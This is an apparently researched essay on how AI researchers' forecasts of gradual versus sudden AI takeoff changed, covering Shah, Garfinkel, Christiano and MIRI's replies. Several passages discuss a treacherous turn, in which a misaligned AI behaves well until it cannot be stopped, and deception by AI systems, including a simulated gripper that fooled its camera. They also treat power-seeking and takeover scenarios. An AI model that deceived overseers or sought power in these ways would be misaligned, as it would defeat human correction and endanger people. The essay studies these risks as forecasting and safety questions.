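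The commenter's own reasoning pointed to continuous takeoff, but his overall forecast was less confident because he gave some weight to people who disagreed. He wrote that he now assumed continuous takeoff in most of his work, because he had no model of his own that predicted a fast one and thought it a bad idea to build on a premise he could not explain. His work may therefore have changed more than his overall forecast did, though he did not name a project he had started or dropped as a result.

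Shah was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, when he was interviewed on 6 August 2019 for AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). Leaving aside other researchers' opinions, he gave a very rough 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if nobody concerned with the long-term future did anything more about it. His biggest reason was that he expected takeoff to be gradual.

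He reasoned that in a gradual takeoff, researchers would see and correct smaller failures before any system could fail in a way that kills everyone. He thought a path to extinction would almost certainly involve an AI deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier, weaker system doing the same. He knew others expected developers to patch the visible problem and carry on. In response, he pointed to the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery of unfair AI systems. He said he was not sure why people's intuitions on this differed so much.

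He also preferred the word "gradual" to "slow", which he thought was misleading because the rise might take little calendar time. He would worry if the world had an AI twice as capable as a human for a few months and then someone suddenly deployed one that was 10,000 times as capable. If AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more. He trusted this estimate less than his others because he found such a world hard to imagine.

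Shah gave no probability for a jump of that kind, saying only that gradual takeoff was much more likely. His other numbers do imply a limit. The overall chance of catastrophe has to be at least as large as the part that comes from sudden jumps:

P(jump) × P(catastrophe | jump) ≤ P(catastrophe)

With 70% for the second term and 10% on the right, the chance of a jump can be at most about 14%. Shah first answered "80 to 90%", and using 80% would raise the limit to about 29%. Both limits are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, which he made aloud in conversation. Still, the lower limit falls within the 10–20% that Christiano later gave to the most extreme kind of fast takeoff. Shah never gave a number for what he believed before 2018, so we can't calculate how much his view changed.

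When the interviewers asked what might change his mind, he mentioned MIRI. He said he didn't clearly understand why its researchers still believed in fast takeoff, and that he expected their reasons to move him towards that view. He then added that he disagreed with MIRI about so much that hearing its reasons might not move him after all. He knew he had seen a detailed case for gradual takeoff but not an equally detailed one for fast takeoff.

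In the interview, he explained his choice of research without mentioning takeoff. Much of his work at the time aimed to get AI researchers to think about what happens when people use AI systems, rather than to solve alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want. He said that for a while he had not seen any alignment research that seemed useful for him to do. If he wrote the April comment, continuous takeoff was an assumption behind his research, but not necessarily his reason for choosing it.

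About five months later he summarized the interview in his Alignment Newsletter and found that he still broadly agreed with it, since no major new evidence against it had come up. He now said he should have put more emphasis on two general reasons for optimism: researchers will get warning signs and will not ignore them, and the arguments for AI risk are not watertight. He also said that three of the four reasons for optimism in his summary were quite weak if takeoff was discontinuous: people will see problems coming and solve them, AI systems will become easier to interpret, and developers have little to gain from racing. The fourth, his doubt that future AI will consist of a separate goal and a general-purpose intelligence for pursuing it, did not depend on gradual takeoff.

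Shah, by then head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, returned to the subject in an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded on 4 December 2025 and published in June 2026. He did not revisit how he first came to expect gradual progress, but he gave a newer reason for expecting it. He said that people had now seen enough examples of AI development to conclude that it "progresses fairly smoothly and continuously", and that an unexpected leap in ability from one model to the next seemed pretty unlikely.

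Shah supported this with a measure his team had worked on with Epoch AI, a research group. They combined the results of many benchmarks into a single score so that they could compare models from 2020 with the newest ones, since no single benchmark covers the whole range. The statistical model behind the score used no information about dates, but when they plotted the scores against release dates, they got roughly a straight line. He proposed to keep plotting the scores and watch for the line to bend upwards.

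This evidence did not exist in 2018, and it differs in kind from Christiano's argument. In another context, Shah did not count the good behaviour of current models as much evidence about superhuman ones, because the problems that had first worried him would arise only with more capable systems. Someone who expects a sudden jump can similarly object that the straight line ends below the level where they expect the jump. For example, aeroplane speeds rose steadily for years before the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped.

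Shah did expect an intelligence explosion at some point, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Progress would then be very fast in calendar time, but he expected it to remain smooth relative to the computing power and labour that went into it. He thought the first AI able to automate AI research might cost more than the people it replaced, because it would explore huge numbers of dead ends that a human researcher would know to avoid. The acceleration would start once the AI became cheaper than human researchers. He expected the process to take years rather than months from the point where AI was barely on a par with them. His reasoning is close to Christiano's claim that a worse version of any powerful AI comes first.

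By 2025 there was also clear evidence that the forecast shaped Shah's work. He is the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out how Google DeepMind intends to make AGI safe (AXRP, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, 2025). The plan rests partly on an "approximate continuity assumption", that progress will be fairly smooth relative to computing power and labour. Shah told Wiblin that, because of this assumption, his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead and does not try to solve every problem of superintelligence in advance.

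He applied the same assumption to testing. If a company sets its danger thresholds low enough to leave a margin, it can rely on month-old tests or tests of the previous model, because abilities will not have jumped in the meantime. He made an exception for a model's intentions. Small changes late in training might change these greatly from one model to the next, so a company that relies on its model being well-behaved has to test each new one before release.

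### Readers of Christiano's post

One reader commented under Christiano's post that it had "caused me to update towards a continuous take-off". The section on humans and chimpanzees influenced this reader most, because they had not noticed how little natural selection had been optimizing for general intelligence in chimpanzees. The other key point for the reader was that slow takeoff means more change, sooner. They had previously thought that people who expected slow takeoff underestimated how much more capable AI could become.

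The point about chimpanzees removes a reason to expect a jump, while the point that slow takeoff means more change sooner corrects a mistake about what Christiano was predicting. Someone who had made that mistake may find that they agreed with him all along, or at least that they were rejecting a view he did not hold. The reader did not say how much each point changed their view. They still regarded fast takeoff as at least a simplifying assumption, because they felt poorly equipped to predict what the world would look like between the first radical changes and superintelligence. They mentioned no change in their work, and nothing in the comment shows whether they worked on AI safety.

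Other readers had misunderstood the word similarly. Raemon, a LessWrong user, had usually heard "slow takeoff" used with a vague implication that existing institutions could handle it. Raemon called Christiano's account the most useful framing of the question so far and drew a graph of the competing curves, but was not sure the account was convincing. Raemon now found continuous takeoff at least plausible, but still thought that an AI improving itself ought to change the shape of the curve.

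The graph also had some influence. One person who nominated Christiano's post in the 2019 review wrote that his arguments had been key but that the graph best summarized "my main update". The post had helped this person picture the years before AGI more clearly and had changed how they talked about those years. They may have changed their forecast, or may only have come to understand the existing forecasts better.

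Another reader liked the post but objected to its terms. This reader had always called a takeoff of a few years fast, because it leaves institutions little time to respond, and suggested calling Christiano's scenario "moderate". Christiano agreed that he should use another term if "slow" misled people. But he thought the disagreement went beyond terminology, because people who expect a fast takeoff usually imagine powerful AI arriving when world output has not doubled in the previous four years.

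Some readers were impressed but reported no change in their forecasts. Qiaochu, who had not seen the point about chimpanzees before, thought about the post for five minutes and then summarized it. The summary said that developers have to trade off qualities such as generality and speed, and that the best available combinations will probably improve gradually. Christiano confirmed that this was his position. Qiaochu found it "reasonably persuasive" but doubted that other people meant the same thing by slow and fast takeoff.

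Another nominator in the review made the broadest claim for the post's influence, calling its arguments one of the most important pieces of conceptual progress in AI safety in several years and writing that they had "shifted a lot of people's opinions significantly". The nominator did not name any of these people or claim to be one of them. The claim comes from someone who was following the debate, and it agrees with Garfinkel's impression that average views had moved. But it can't be checked against particular people or added to the count of people who reported a change in their own forecasts.

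The result of the vote also doesn't show that Christiano's post moved users toward gradual takeoff, because they could think highly of a post without accepting its conclusion. His post ranked in the top ten of the twenty posts about AI, but so did Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. One reviewer praised Christiano's post for being fair to people who disagreed with him, but still thought it did not belong in the collection because anyone who had not followed the earlier debate would find it hard to understand.

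### Researchers who already expected gradual progress

AI Impacts also interviewed Christiano, Robin Hanson and Adam Gleave, another AI safety researcher. Shah summarized these conversations alongside his own in the Alignment Newsletter and concluded that all four found discontinuities relatively unlikely. Of the four, only Shah is on record as having moved toward gradual takeoff. All four were also optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default", so their agreement doesn't show how common the view was among researchers in general.

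Gleave saw little reason to expect discontinuous progress, because AI seemed to be advancing through greater computing power rather than fundamental insights. This mattered to him because a discontinuity was one way someone might build an AI able to fight all of humanity, starting with no resources or legal protection. He was unsure that anyone would build such an AI. He gave about a 10% chance that making AI safe would be as hard as a caricature of MIRI's position suggests, in which any design is unsafe unless it rests on mathematical principles. This is his view at one date, and there is no earlier forecast to compare it with.

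Christiano reported no change in his view of takeoff. He had already published his forecast, and his interview was mostly about how likely AI is to go wrong. He estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%. He thought the arguments for disaster were plausible but saw several separate ways each might fail: there may be no problem, a little effort may be enough to deal with it, or people may agree not to build dangerous systems. He said he expected evidence from more powerful AI to be the main thing that would change his mind.

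Hanson had taken the same side in 2008. In 2019 he still expected AI progress to be incremental, as in most fields, and now argued from this that advanced AI was probably centuries away. He still saw intelligence as a collection of many tools that people would have to find one by one, rather than one simple discovery.

Shah agreed with most of what Hanson said, but on this point he took a position between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's. He thought humans can pick up so many tasks so quickly because of a few underlying abilities, such as learning from other people's culture, and that almost every task needs these abilities at close to human level. So although he had moved "quite strongly" towards continuous takeoff, he still expected the number of tasks at which AI beats humans to shoot up when AI reaches that level. He disliked this widely used measure because it would show little progress until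 AI was nearly at human level, even if the underlying abilities were improving steadily.

Hanson also remarked that many researchers were distancing themselves from the scenario he and Yudkowsky had argued over in 2008. They now based the case for AI risk on principal–agent problems, which arise when someone relies on an agent whose interests differ from their own. In this case, the agent would also be much more intelligent than the person relying on it. Hanson was a long-standing critic with no obvious reason to exaggerate the influence of Christiano's essay, so his remark is useful evidence that the public argument had changed. It doesn't show whether the researchers he had in mind had ever believed in a sudden jump.

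## Why did Ben Garfinkel stop finding the sudden-jump argument compelling?

Unlike Shah, who started out undecided, Ben Garfinkel found the older case for an AI catastrophe convincing before he came to doubt it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* first got him interested in AI, and its account of a single system causing havoc persuaded him. He describes this in his 80,000 Hours interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

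In the argument Garfinkel gave up, an AI about as capable as a person soon becomes far more capable than anyone, then pursues a goal that its designers got subtly wrong, and nobody can stop it. The first half is about takeoff and the second is about alignment. Garfinkel came to doubt both halves, so we can't infer from his loss of confidence in the whole argument how much his takeoff forecast changed.

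### The 2018 talk

Garfinkel's doubts first reached a wide audience through a talk in London to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them were considering careers in AI. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) told them that the published arguments for an AI catastrophe were not decisive. There was very little to read apart from *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and most of it predated the rise of deep learning.

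Garfinkel also had three specific complaints. He thought it was unclear why one system's abilities should be expected to jump massively. In the usual stories, someone builds a capable system and then gives it a goal, whereas machine-learning researchers usually choose the goal or feedback first and the system becomes capable afterwards. He also objected to the stories' assumption that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn, because machines had learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks that nobody can specify precisely either.

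Only the first complaint is about takeoff, and Garfinkel made no argument of his own for it. He called the question "wooly" and recommended what Grace and Christiano had written. He therefore knew their work by then, but it is unclear from the talk whether it had changed his mind or supported doubts he already had.

Garfinkel also warned about "justification drift", in which a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons change. When asked whether he had seen this happen, he said that he himself had first worried mostly about catastrophic accidents and now gave relatively more weight to political instability, such as a war between great powers. He had also met technical researchers who used to worry especially about an intelligence explosion and now made arguments that didn't depend on one massive jump. He did not name them, and they may have changed their arguments without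 changing their forecasts.

### The brain in a box

The interview came out in July 2020. Garfinkel remembered recording it about a year earlier, but 80,000 Hours replied in his question thread that the gap was nine months. It added that he and his interviewer, Howie Lempel, had re-recorded several parts, so some of what he says may date from 2020.

Garfinkel's main objection was to a scenario he called the "brain in a box", a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI produces narrow tools for years, such as self-driving cars and programs that read medical scans, and the world stays much as it is. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a single system that matches a person at most mental tasks. Garfinkel thought that many accounts of AI risk assumed this scenario and addressed only what would happen next.

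He therefore distinguishes two jumps that people tend to conflate. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, a draft linked from the interview, Garfinkel (2020) calls them "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath". Sudden emergence is the arrival of human-like AI in a world without close precedents for it, and the explosive aftermath is the leap from that AI to something vastly more capable. Yudkowsky's 2008 feedback argument is mainly about the aftermath, so someone could accept it and still doubt that sudden emergence will happen.

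Garfinkel thought it more natural to expect what he called smooth expansion. On this view, AI systems can do some tasks each year that they couldn't do the year before. Generality comes in degrees, and individual systems gradually become more general, plan further ahead and work more independently. Eventually, the first system that can do everything a person can will probably be far better than people at most of those things, and many other powerful systems will already have transformed the world.

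He also took seriously his colleague Eric Drexler's proposal that very general systems may never matter much. Building two specialised programs is often easier than building one that does both jobs well, and economies tend to become more specialised as they grow. Garfinkel thought the most likely outcome was a mixture of systems with different degrees of generality, which would emerge gradually and be hard to describe.

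Lempel asked why a narrow AI that was good at programming AI would not quickly produce a general one. Garfinkel replied that research is not a single task. Making a better computer chip, for example, includes designing it, finding materials and building factories. He expected AI to take over such tasks a few at a time, so that there would be no single year in which science went from human to automated. The chip example favours his argument, though, because so much of the work is physical. Research on AI software has fewer physical steps, so AI might automate most of it much sooner.

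Lempel and colleagues also got him to give numbers, which he did with obvious reluctance. He put the chance of a really large jump, like the one in the classic arguments, below 10%, and called the figure "somewhat made up". He gave at least a one in three chance that economic and technological change will eventually become radically faster. If it does, he put the chance that the acceleration itself takes two years or less below 5%. With exactly one in three for the first part, the combined chance is under 2%:

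1/3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.017

Christiano's later figures were higher. The definitions don't match exactly, but Garfinkel seems to have been more confident of a gradual takeoff than Christiano was.

### Why the case for a jump did not persuade him

Garfinkel had heard several arguments for sudden emergence, mostly in conversation. One compared humans with chimpanzees. He had never seen anyone develop it for more than a page as an argument for discontinuity in AI, and he said that a careful version, comparing what happened in human evolution with how developers build AI, would be the thing most likely to change his mind. Another argument was that one brilliant insight might lead to general intelligence. But he thought AI had advanced mostly through cheaper computing power and many small improvements, as Hanson had argued in 2008.

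A third reason to expect a sudden jump is based on computing power. If the human brain does about as much computation as the largest AI training runs, or not much more, and computing power is what matters most, AI that can do all human work might be only a few years away. Present systems are nowhere near that, so the remaining progress would have to be abrupt. Garfinkel did not follow every step of this argument, but he accepted the general point that the sooner someone expects human-level AI, the bigger the jump they have to expect. People can therefore disagree about takeoff because they disagree about when human-level AI will arrive.

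Without a detailed case for a jump, he relied on the general rule that technology tends to improve continuously. Some people had told him this was unfair to arguments nobody had yet written up. They had a point, since an argument can be sound before anyone publishes it. His assumption of continuity also depends on how rare jumps are, and Grace's April 2020 results made them look more common than she had thought.

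Daniel Kokotajlo, a main author of that AI Impacts investigation, said in the question thread that he was interested in writing a case for sudden emergence but doubted it was worth the time. He thought that even if he tripled everyone's credence in it, people should change what they were doing by perhaps 10% at most. Garfinkel disagreed, and called sudden emergence one of the biggest cruxes for how worried people should be about AI. When another user later asked whether he had written the piece, Kokotajlo said he had not but was moving it up his list.

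*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* makes a different objection, that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or the 2008 debate. Garfinkel had partly granted this for the brain in a box, since he did not remember anything in the book that directly argued for it over smooth expansion. He claimed that the argument relies on this picture without defending it. That is harder to prove than if the book had argued for it explicitly, and Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that his own argument would survive a two-year rise. But a two-year rise would still fit the brain-in-a-box picture if it began with one human-like system in an otherwise unchanged world.

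### Would people notice the flaws in time?

Garfinkel's optimism about alignment largely depends on takeoff being gradual. Like Shah, he expected gradual progress to bring small failures that people could learn from before any catastrophic one. He added that people could extrapolate from trends and prepare, as they can for climate change, though he admitted they are not handling that very well. They would also have useful AI tools to help.

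The standard objection is the "treacherous turn". A capable AI with the wrong goal has a reason to behave well until it is too powerful to shut down, so there may be no small failures to learn from. Garfinkel answered that clumsy deception should come before skilled deception. He mentioned a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Even if systems got away with deception 90% of the time, he said, people would catch some of them if there were enough such systems.

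The arithmetic supports Garfinkel if the systems are independent. If each deceptive system has a 90% chance of escaping notice, the chance that all of them do is 35% for ten systems and about 0.5% for fifty. But thousands of copies of one model are not independent, and 90% is too low if a system attempts deception only when it is almost certain to succeed. Garfinkel's reply is strongest when there are many different systems and their abilities increase in small steps. He accepted that it gets weaker as progress gets more abrupt.

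In the thread, a commenter named Elliot objected that training could not reproduce the situation of an AI that has become the most powerful agent on Earth, so the AI might look safe right up to that point. Garfinkel replied that two things would both have to go wrong. Promising methods for teaching an AI human preferences would have to produce a murderous system, and nobody could have noticed serious problems with those methods earlier. He doubted both, and said his doubt about the second was closely tied to his expectation of continuous progress. If progress is continuous, developers will have trained countless systems over several years, so no single training run will be decisive.

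### Goals and capabilities

Garfinkel's second objection, about alignment, would hold even if he expected a jump. He accepts the orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent system could in principle have almost any goal, but he rejects what he calls in his slides the "process orthogonality thesis", the idea that making a system capable and giving it goals are separate jobs. On that view, capabilities keep improving by themselves, and safety researchers have to work out how to specify the right goal before a deadline.

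Garfinkel gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that is rewarded only for reducing dust. As it learns, it starts throwing out dusty valuables and ripping open cushions, so the developer can see that the goal is wrong long before the robot is clever enough to be dangerous. To build a robot that people want, developers first have to find a way to teach it what people care about, which is alignment work. Slow progress in alignment therefore holds back useful AI, so there is less of a race between the two.

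Garfinkel himself identified the main weakness, which is that when an AI plans a city, bad results are much harder to spot than a torn cushion, and alignment techniques might be good enough to make the system look sensible without making it safe. Another commenter pointed out that if goals and capabilities develop together, developers might know exactly what goal they want and still be able to build only systems with a different one. Garfinkel agreed that this was possible but was not very worried, because he expected strong commercial reasons to develop better ways of teaching preferences and thought no sane person would knowingly release a system that was going to destroy them. The remaining risks were states that might build such systems as doomsday weapons and groups that want to end the world, and he thought disaster from either was unlikely.

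Garfinkel's third objection is also about alignment. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an AI with almost any goal will find power and resources useful, so most possible AIs would be dangerous. Garfinkel replied that counting possible designs is a poor way to predict what engineers will make. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one open, but nobody builds aeroplanes that way. This reply works only if engineers can steer away from the dangerous designs, and his previous two objections are his reasons for thinking they can. Gradual progress therefore supports this objection too. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also attacks this step, arguing that none of the leading defences establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to support the fear of power-seeking AI.

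One reader suggested that the classic arguments were a vague first sketch that people had taken too literally, so there was no need to call them mistaken. Garfinkel clarified that he did not think either the orthogonality thesis or the instrumental convergence thesis was false. He thought they were nowhere near enough to establish a high level of risk, although people had often presented them as nearly enough.

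### Could a small lead be enough?

Elliot also raised the most important objection to the claim that gradual progress is safer. Suppose progress is fairly smooth and the world is full of powerful narrow AI. One group then builds the first system clearly more intelligent than a person and puts it in charge of all the group's narrow tools. If the nearest competitor is a few months behind, that lead might be enough for the group, or its AI, to pull ahead of everyone else.

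Garfinkel answered that if progress is smooth, there is no sharp line between having AGI and not having it. Even the job of managing other AI systems would pass to machines gradually. He wrote that the smoother progress is, the harder it becomes to explain how one group could get far ahead. But he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for that to happen, and he did not say whether a lead of a few months would be enough.

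How much a lead matters depends on the speed of progress as well as its smoothness. If abilities double every *d* months, a group that is *m* months ahead has systems 2^(m/d) times as capable as its rival's. With a three-month lead, its systems are 19% more capable if abilities double once a year and eight times as capable if they double every month, though progress is smooth in both cases. Since Christiano expects each doubling to take less time than the one before, a lead that hardly matters early in a takeoff could become decisive later. Garfinkel's answer therefore covers the early part of a takeoff well, but is weaker on the later part.

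Elliot also asked whether several badly aligned AIs might keep one another in check. Garfinkel did not expect them to, and compared the idea to endangered gorillas expecting warring human communities to balance each other out. He thought the benefit of gradual progress was that people could learn from mistakes, and that distributing power more widely added little safety by itself.

### What moved him and what he kept

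Garfinkel gives no date for his change of mind and does not say that any one text caused it. He comes closest in a reply to Wei Dai, who had objected to a slide implying that nobody had noticed the problems until recently. Garfinkel wrote that many people, himself included, had become more sceptical of the classic arguments over the previous two or three years. He thought this was at least partly because of new criticisms or better versions of old ones, such as Christiano's 2018 post, which he said seemed to have been "pretty influential in shifting views within the community". He counts himself in that community, so he probably means that the post influenced him too, but he doesn't say so explicitly.

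He added that he saw no clear reason why the post could not have been written in the mid-2000s. That seems right about its core, because neither the claim that a slightly worse AI comes first nor the reply about chimpanzees depends on evidence from modern machine learning. In the interview he praised Hanson, Grace and the writer Brian Tomasik for making similar criticisms earlier, and said he found it a bit mysterious that these had had so little influence. If he is right, the post persuaded people by its reasoning, and they could have accepted much the same reasoning years earlier.

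Garfinkel quantified only one change in his views, telling Lempel and colleagues that he now thought an existential accident was roughly ten times less likely than he had before. In the thread, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1–1%. When a reader inferred that he had started at 1–10%, he replied that the figures sounded reasonable. He never gave a figure for how likely he once thought a sudden jump was, and in 2020 he was unsure exactly what he used to believe. The tenfold drop therefore reflects his doubts about takeoff and alignment together.

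He still supported work on AI safety and governance. In 2018 he had estimated that fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on either with a focus on the very long term, and he thought the field was a much better choice than most others. In 2020 he still encouraged people with machine learning backgrounds to go into alignment, but he was uncomfortable telling someone drawn to biology to switch. He noted that making and marketing the film *The Boss Baby* had cost more than anyone had ever spent on this kind of AI research, and said the field deserved at least five times the film's budget. By May 2023 he was acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023).

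Garfinkel wrote that the more gradual progress is, the more important political instability and bad long-term outcomes become compared with alignment failures. Even so, he thought it at least plausible that safety and governance researchers would do the most good by preparing for something like a brain in a box. He reasoned that more research might solve the technical problem, whereas some of the political problems might require stronger international institutions than have ever existed. He was uncomfortable with that conclusion and had not fully worked out why.

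## Why did researchers at MIRI keep expecting a sudden jump?

Garfinkel stopped finding the case for a sudden jump compelling partly because he could not find a detailed defence of it. The people best placed to write one worked at MIRI, and they knew the opposing arguments. Yudkowsky told a commenter on his 2021 discussion with Christiano that he had read Christiano's essay when it came out. He still expected a sudden jump, as did Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and Rob Bensinger, who worked on its communications. But for more than three years, they published only a few paragraphs in reply to Christiano and Grace.

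### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky had found new support for his view four months before Christiano and Grace published. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a version of its Go program that learned only by playing against itself, and Yudkowsky discussed it in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). The program used no hand-designed features, ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, and reached a superhuman level after three days. It was simpler than earlier versions and stronger than any of them.

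Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson, who had argued in 2008 that AI improves mostly by accumulating many small pieces of content. AlphaGo Zero used nothing people had learned about Go and played better without it. Hanson had also expected AI developers to depend on components from across a whole industry, which should keep any one developer from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could quickly build a rival, it was because Google had chips that others could not get, DeepMind was unusually skilled at using existing ideas, or both.

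He also emphasised how fast AlphaGo Zero had improved. His 2008 argument had mostly been about self-improvement, and AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, so it did not test that argument. But it did suggest that AI could improve very quickly even without the feedback that Hanson had questioned.

MIRI (2017) reported the argument in its November newsletter, along with Hanson's reply that one capable system built around one simple tool is little evidence about how complex a broadly capable system must be. Hanson thought it would be better to look at the strongest broad systems that exist, arguably including the human brain. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play it against itself millions of times. His reply is therefore a good objection to the claim about content, though it does not explain why one laboratory was so far ahead.

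### The first replies to Grace and Christiano

Yudkowsky first commented on Grace's piece in a few brief remarks on Twitter in 2018, which Bensinger copied to LessWrong. Yudkowsky was grateful for the piece and thought it had already raised the level of the debate by a lot. But he did not see why it mattered that evolution had not been selecting for scientific ability, given how quickly human ancestors got better at such things. He could think of one argument that might lie behind the point, but did not know whether it was the intended one.

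He also found it hard to tell two uses of the historical record apart. Grace might be using average rates of technological progress as evidence about how much improvement a given amount of effort produces, or might be putting AI in the same class as other technologies and asking anyone who disagreed for very strong proof. He hoped to write a fuller reply soon.

Soares objected to the word "discontinuity" because, in his experience, people usually used it to describe misreadings of his position. He expected self-rewriting systems to gain intelligence in leaps, but he did not think this was the main disagreement. He expected different groups to build AI in different ways, with each system improving along its own curve. Some curves would be very steep early on, as they were for Google's search engine when it went from not working to working a little. He thought a new system might surpass all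 human knowledge "in an afternoon" soon after its developers finished it. For Soares, the question was whether early AGI would improve mainly because existing systems moved further along their curves or because new systems arrived on steeper ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best existing system scores 100 and gains 10 points a year. A new system starts at zero and gains 50 points a day. It matches the existing system after two days and scores 350 after a week. Each system improves steadily, but the best available system is now about 25 years ahead of the old trend.

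Grace replied that she had meant this all along. She usually used "discontinuity" to mean that one system did much better than the system before it, and a leap during training mattered to her only if it led to that. Soares's distinction therefore helps explain how a jump could happen, but AI Impacts' evidence that such jumps are rare still applies. Christiano's basic argument also still applies, because somebody might first build a system whose curve is only moderately steep.

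### Why MIRI did not answer at length

In April 2019, a LessWrong user asked whether anyone had rebutted Christiano and AI Impacts. Bensinger replied that MIRI's researchers had not had time to write a thorough response, because their views had many parts that would take work to explain and they were trying to spend as little time as possible on anything but their main research. He added that this silence did not mean Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues now agreed with Christiano. He gave two reasons for the disagreement and said the list was incomplete.

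One reason was that some people at MIRI, including Soares, suspected that the world might already have a hardware overhang, or be closer to one than other researchers believed. In a hardware overhang, far more computing power is available than a new algorithm needs. If a company discovers how to run a human-level AI on a thousandth of the hardware it already owns, it can run a thousand copies at once, or try a much larger version.

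The second reason was that MIRI's researchers thought AGI was more likely to be something novel that depended on new insights. Bensinger offered what he called an unfair caricature, in which two people in the early twentieth century make very different predictions about the power of a nuclear bomb because one pictures improved TNT and the other a small sun. He stressed that he was not arguing AI would jump because some other technologies had.

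AI Impacts had argued that developers would already be using huge amounts of hardware by the time they got near AGI, which would leave little room for a sudden increase. But if AGI needs an insight that nobody has had, developers may buy all that hardware for other purposes, and the insight could then suddenly let them use it much more effectively. This case for a jump is weaker if the first version of the insight works badly and needs years of refinement, as Christiano would expect.

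In 2021, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for writing so little. He said that he had already written much longer essays against Hanson's arguments without persuading the people who found those arguments convincing, and that if he answered one essay in favour of slow takeoff, another would appear three months later. Bensinger called the 2021 exchange the first proper response from MIRI to Christiano's essay, and thought that some people had not known that Yudkowsky still expected a hard takeoff.

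### Smoothness in hindsight

The exchange began on 14 September 2021, after Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond to the essay. Yudkowsky mainly objected that anyone can find a smooth path to an invention in hindsight. Scientists in Chicago had a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction only an hour before they had the first one that could. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky therefore accepted that a slightly worse AI will come before a very powerful one, but denied that it must come years earlier or have nearly as large an effect.

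Yudkowsky thought Christiano had not justified moving from a claim about designs to a claim about their effects. A system may contain 95% of the technology in its successor but have less than 10% of its impact. He asked where the earlier company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and who had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that did a tenth as many transactions. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing also has a reason to wait to act until it is certain it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could cause a large and sudden change in its behaviour.

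Yudkowsky made the same point about self-improvement by comparing it with a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in the reactor can make an enormous difference to what happens. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, so after *n* generations one neutron has become *kⁿ* on average. After 10,000 generations, almost no neutrons are left if *k* is 0.999, but there are about 22,000 for every one at the start if *k* is 1.001.

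The same formula also offers Christiano some support, because growth is slow just above the threshold. At *k* = 1.001 the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double, while at *k* = 1.1 it takes about seven. How much warning people get depends on how quickly *k* rises after it passes 1, and the comparison cannot show how quickly that would happen with AI. Yudkowsky thought AI that was mediocre at improving itself might come a month, or perhaps an hour, before AI that was great at it. Christiano compared AI overtaking human researchers to cultural evolution overtaking biological evolution, which he thought happened when cultural evolution became equally fast.

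Yudkowsky did not accept Christiano's reply about chimpanzees either. He agreed that people are trying to build general systems and evolution was not, so progress in generality should look at least somewhat different. But he argued that natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes. If a few changes turned an ape's brain into one that could eventually design nuclear reactors, then a small change in design can bring a huge range of new abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. He thought Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently, and had then gone back to assuming that it would develop smoothly.

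The human case is relevant because it shows that one path to general intelligence had a steep section, but it does not show that AI developers will take that path. Yudkowsky granted that the training methods behind systems such as GPT-3 might produce a wider range of intermediate abilities.

A week later Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, returned to the question of what had changed between apes and humans. Christiano thought the main change was a larger brain with more neurons. Yudkowsky replied that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and that if larger brains reliably brought more intelligence, large dinosaurs should have benefited long before. He believed that better algorithms had to come first, and that they then made larger brains worth having. Christiano answered that elephants need large brains to run large bodies. He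 added that brains had been growing unusually quickly in primates and birds well before humans appeared, so whatever made humans special was probably already at work in chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky said his views on takeoff would change if the human advantage had come mostly from a larger brain of the same design. In that case, he would find intelligence less frightening. This is one of the few times he named a fact that would change his mind.

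### Why the economy might show nothing

Yudkowsky readily predicted that takeoff would not be slow by Christiano's test of world output. He thought the economy would most likely keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

He thought this was because laws and institutions would stop people from using early AI, not because it would be useless. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time goes on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. Laws already limit house building and migration, either of which could make the world much richer, and he expected governments to restrict AI in the same way. World output also has so many components that a large improvement in one barely changes the total. A dangerous AI would not need permits or customers, so none of this would slow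 it down.

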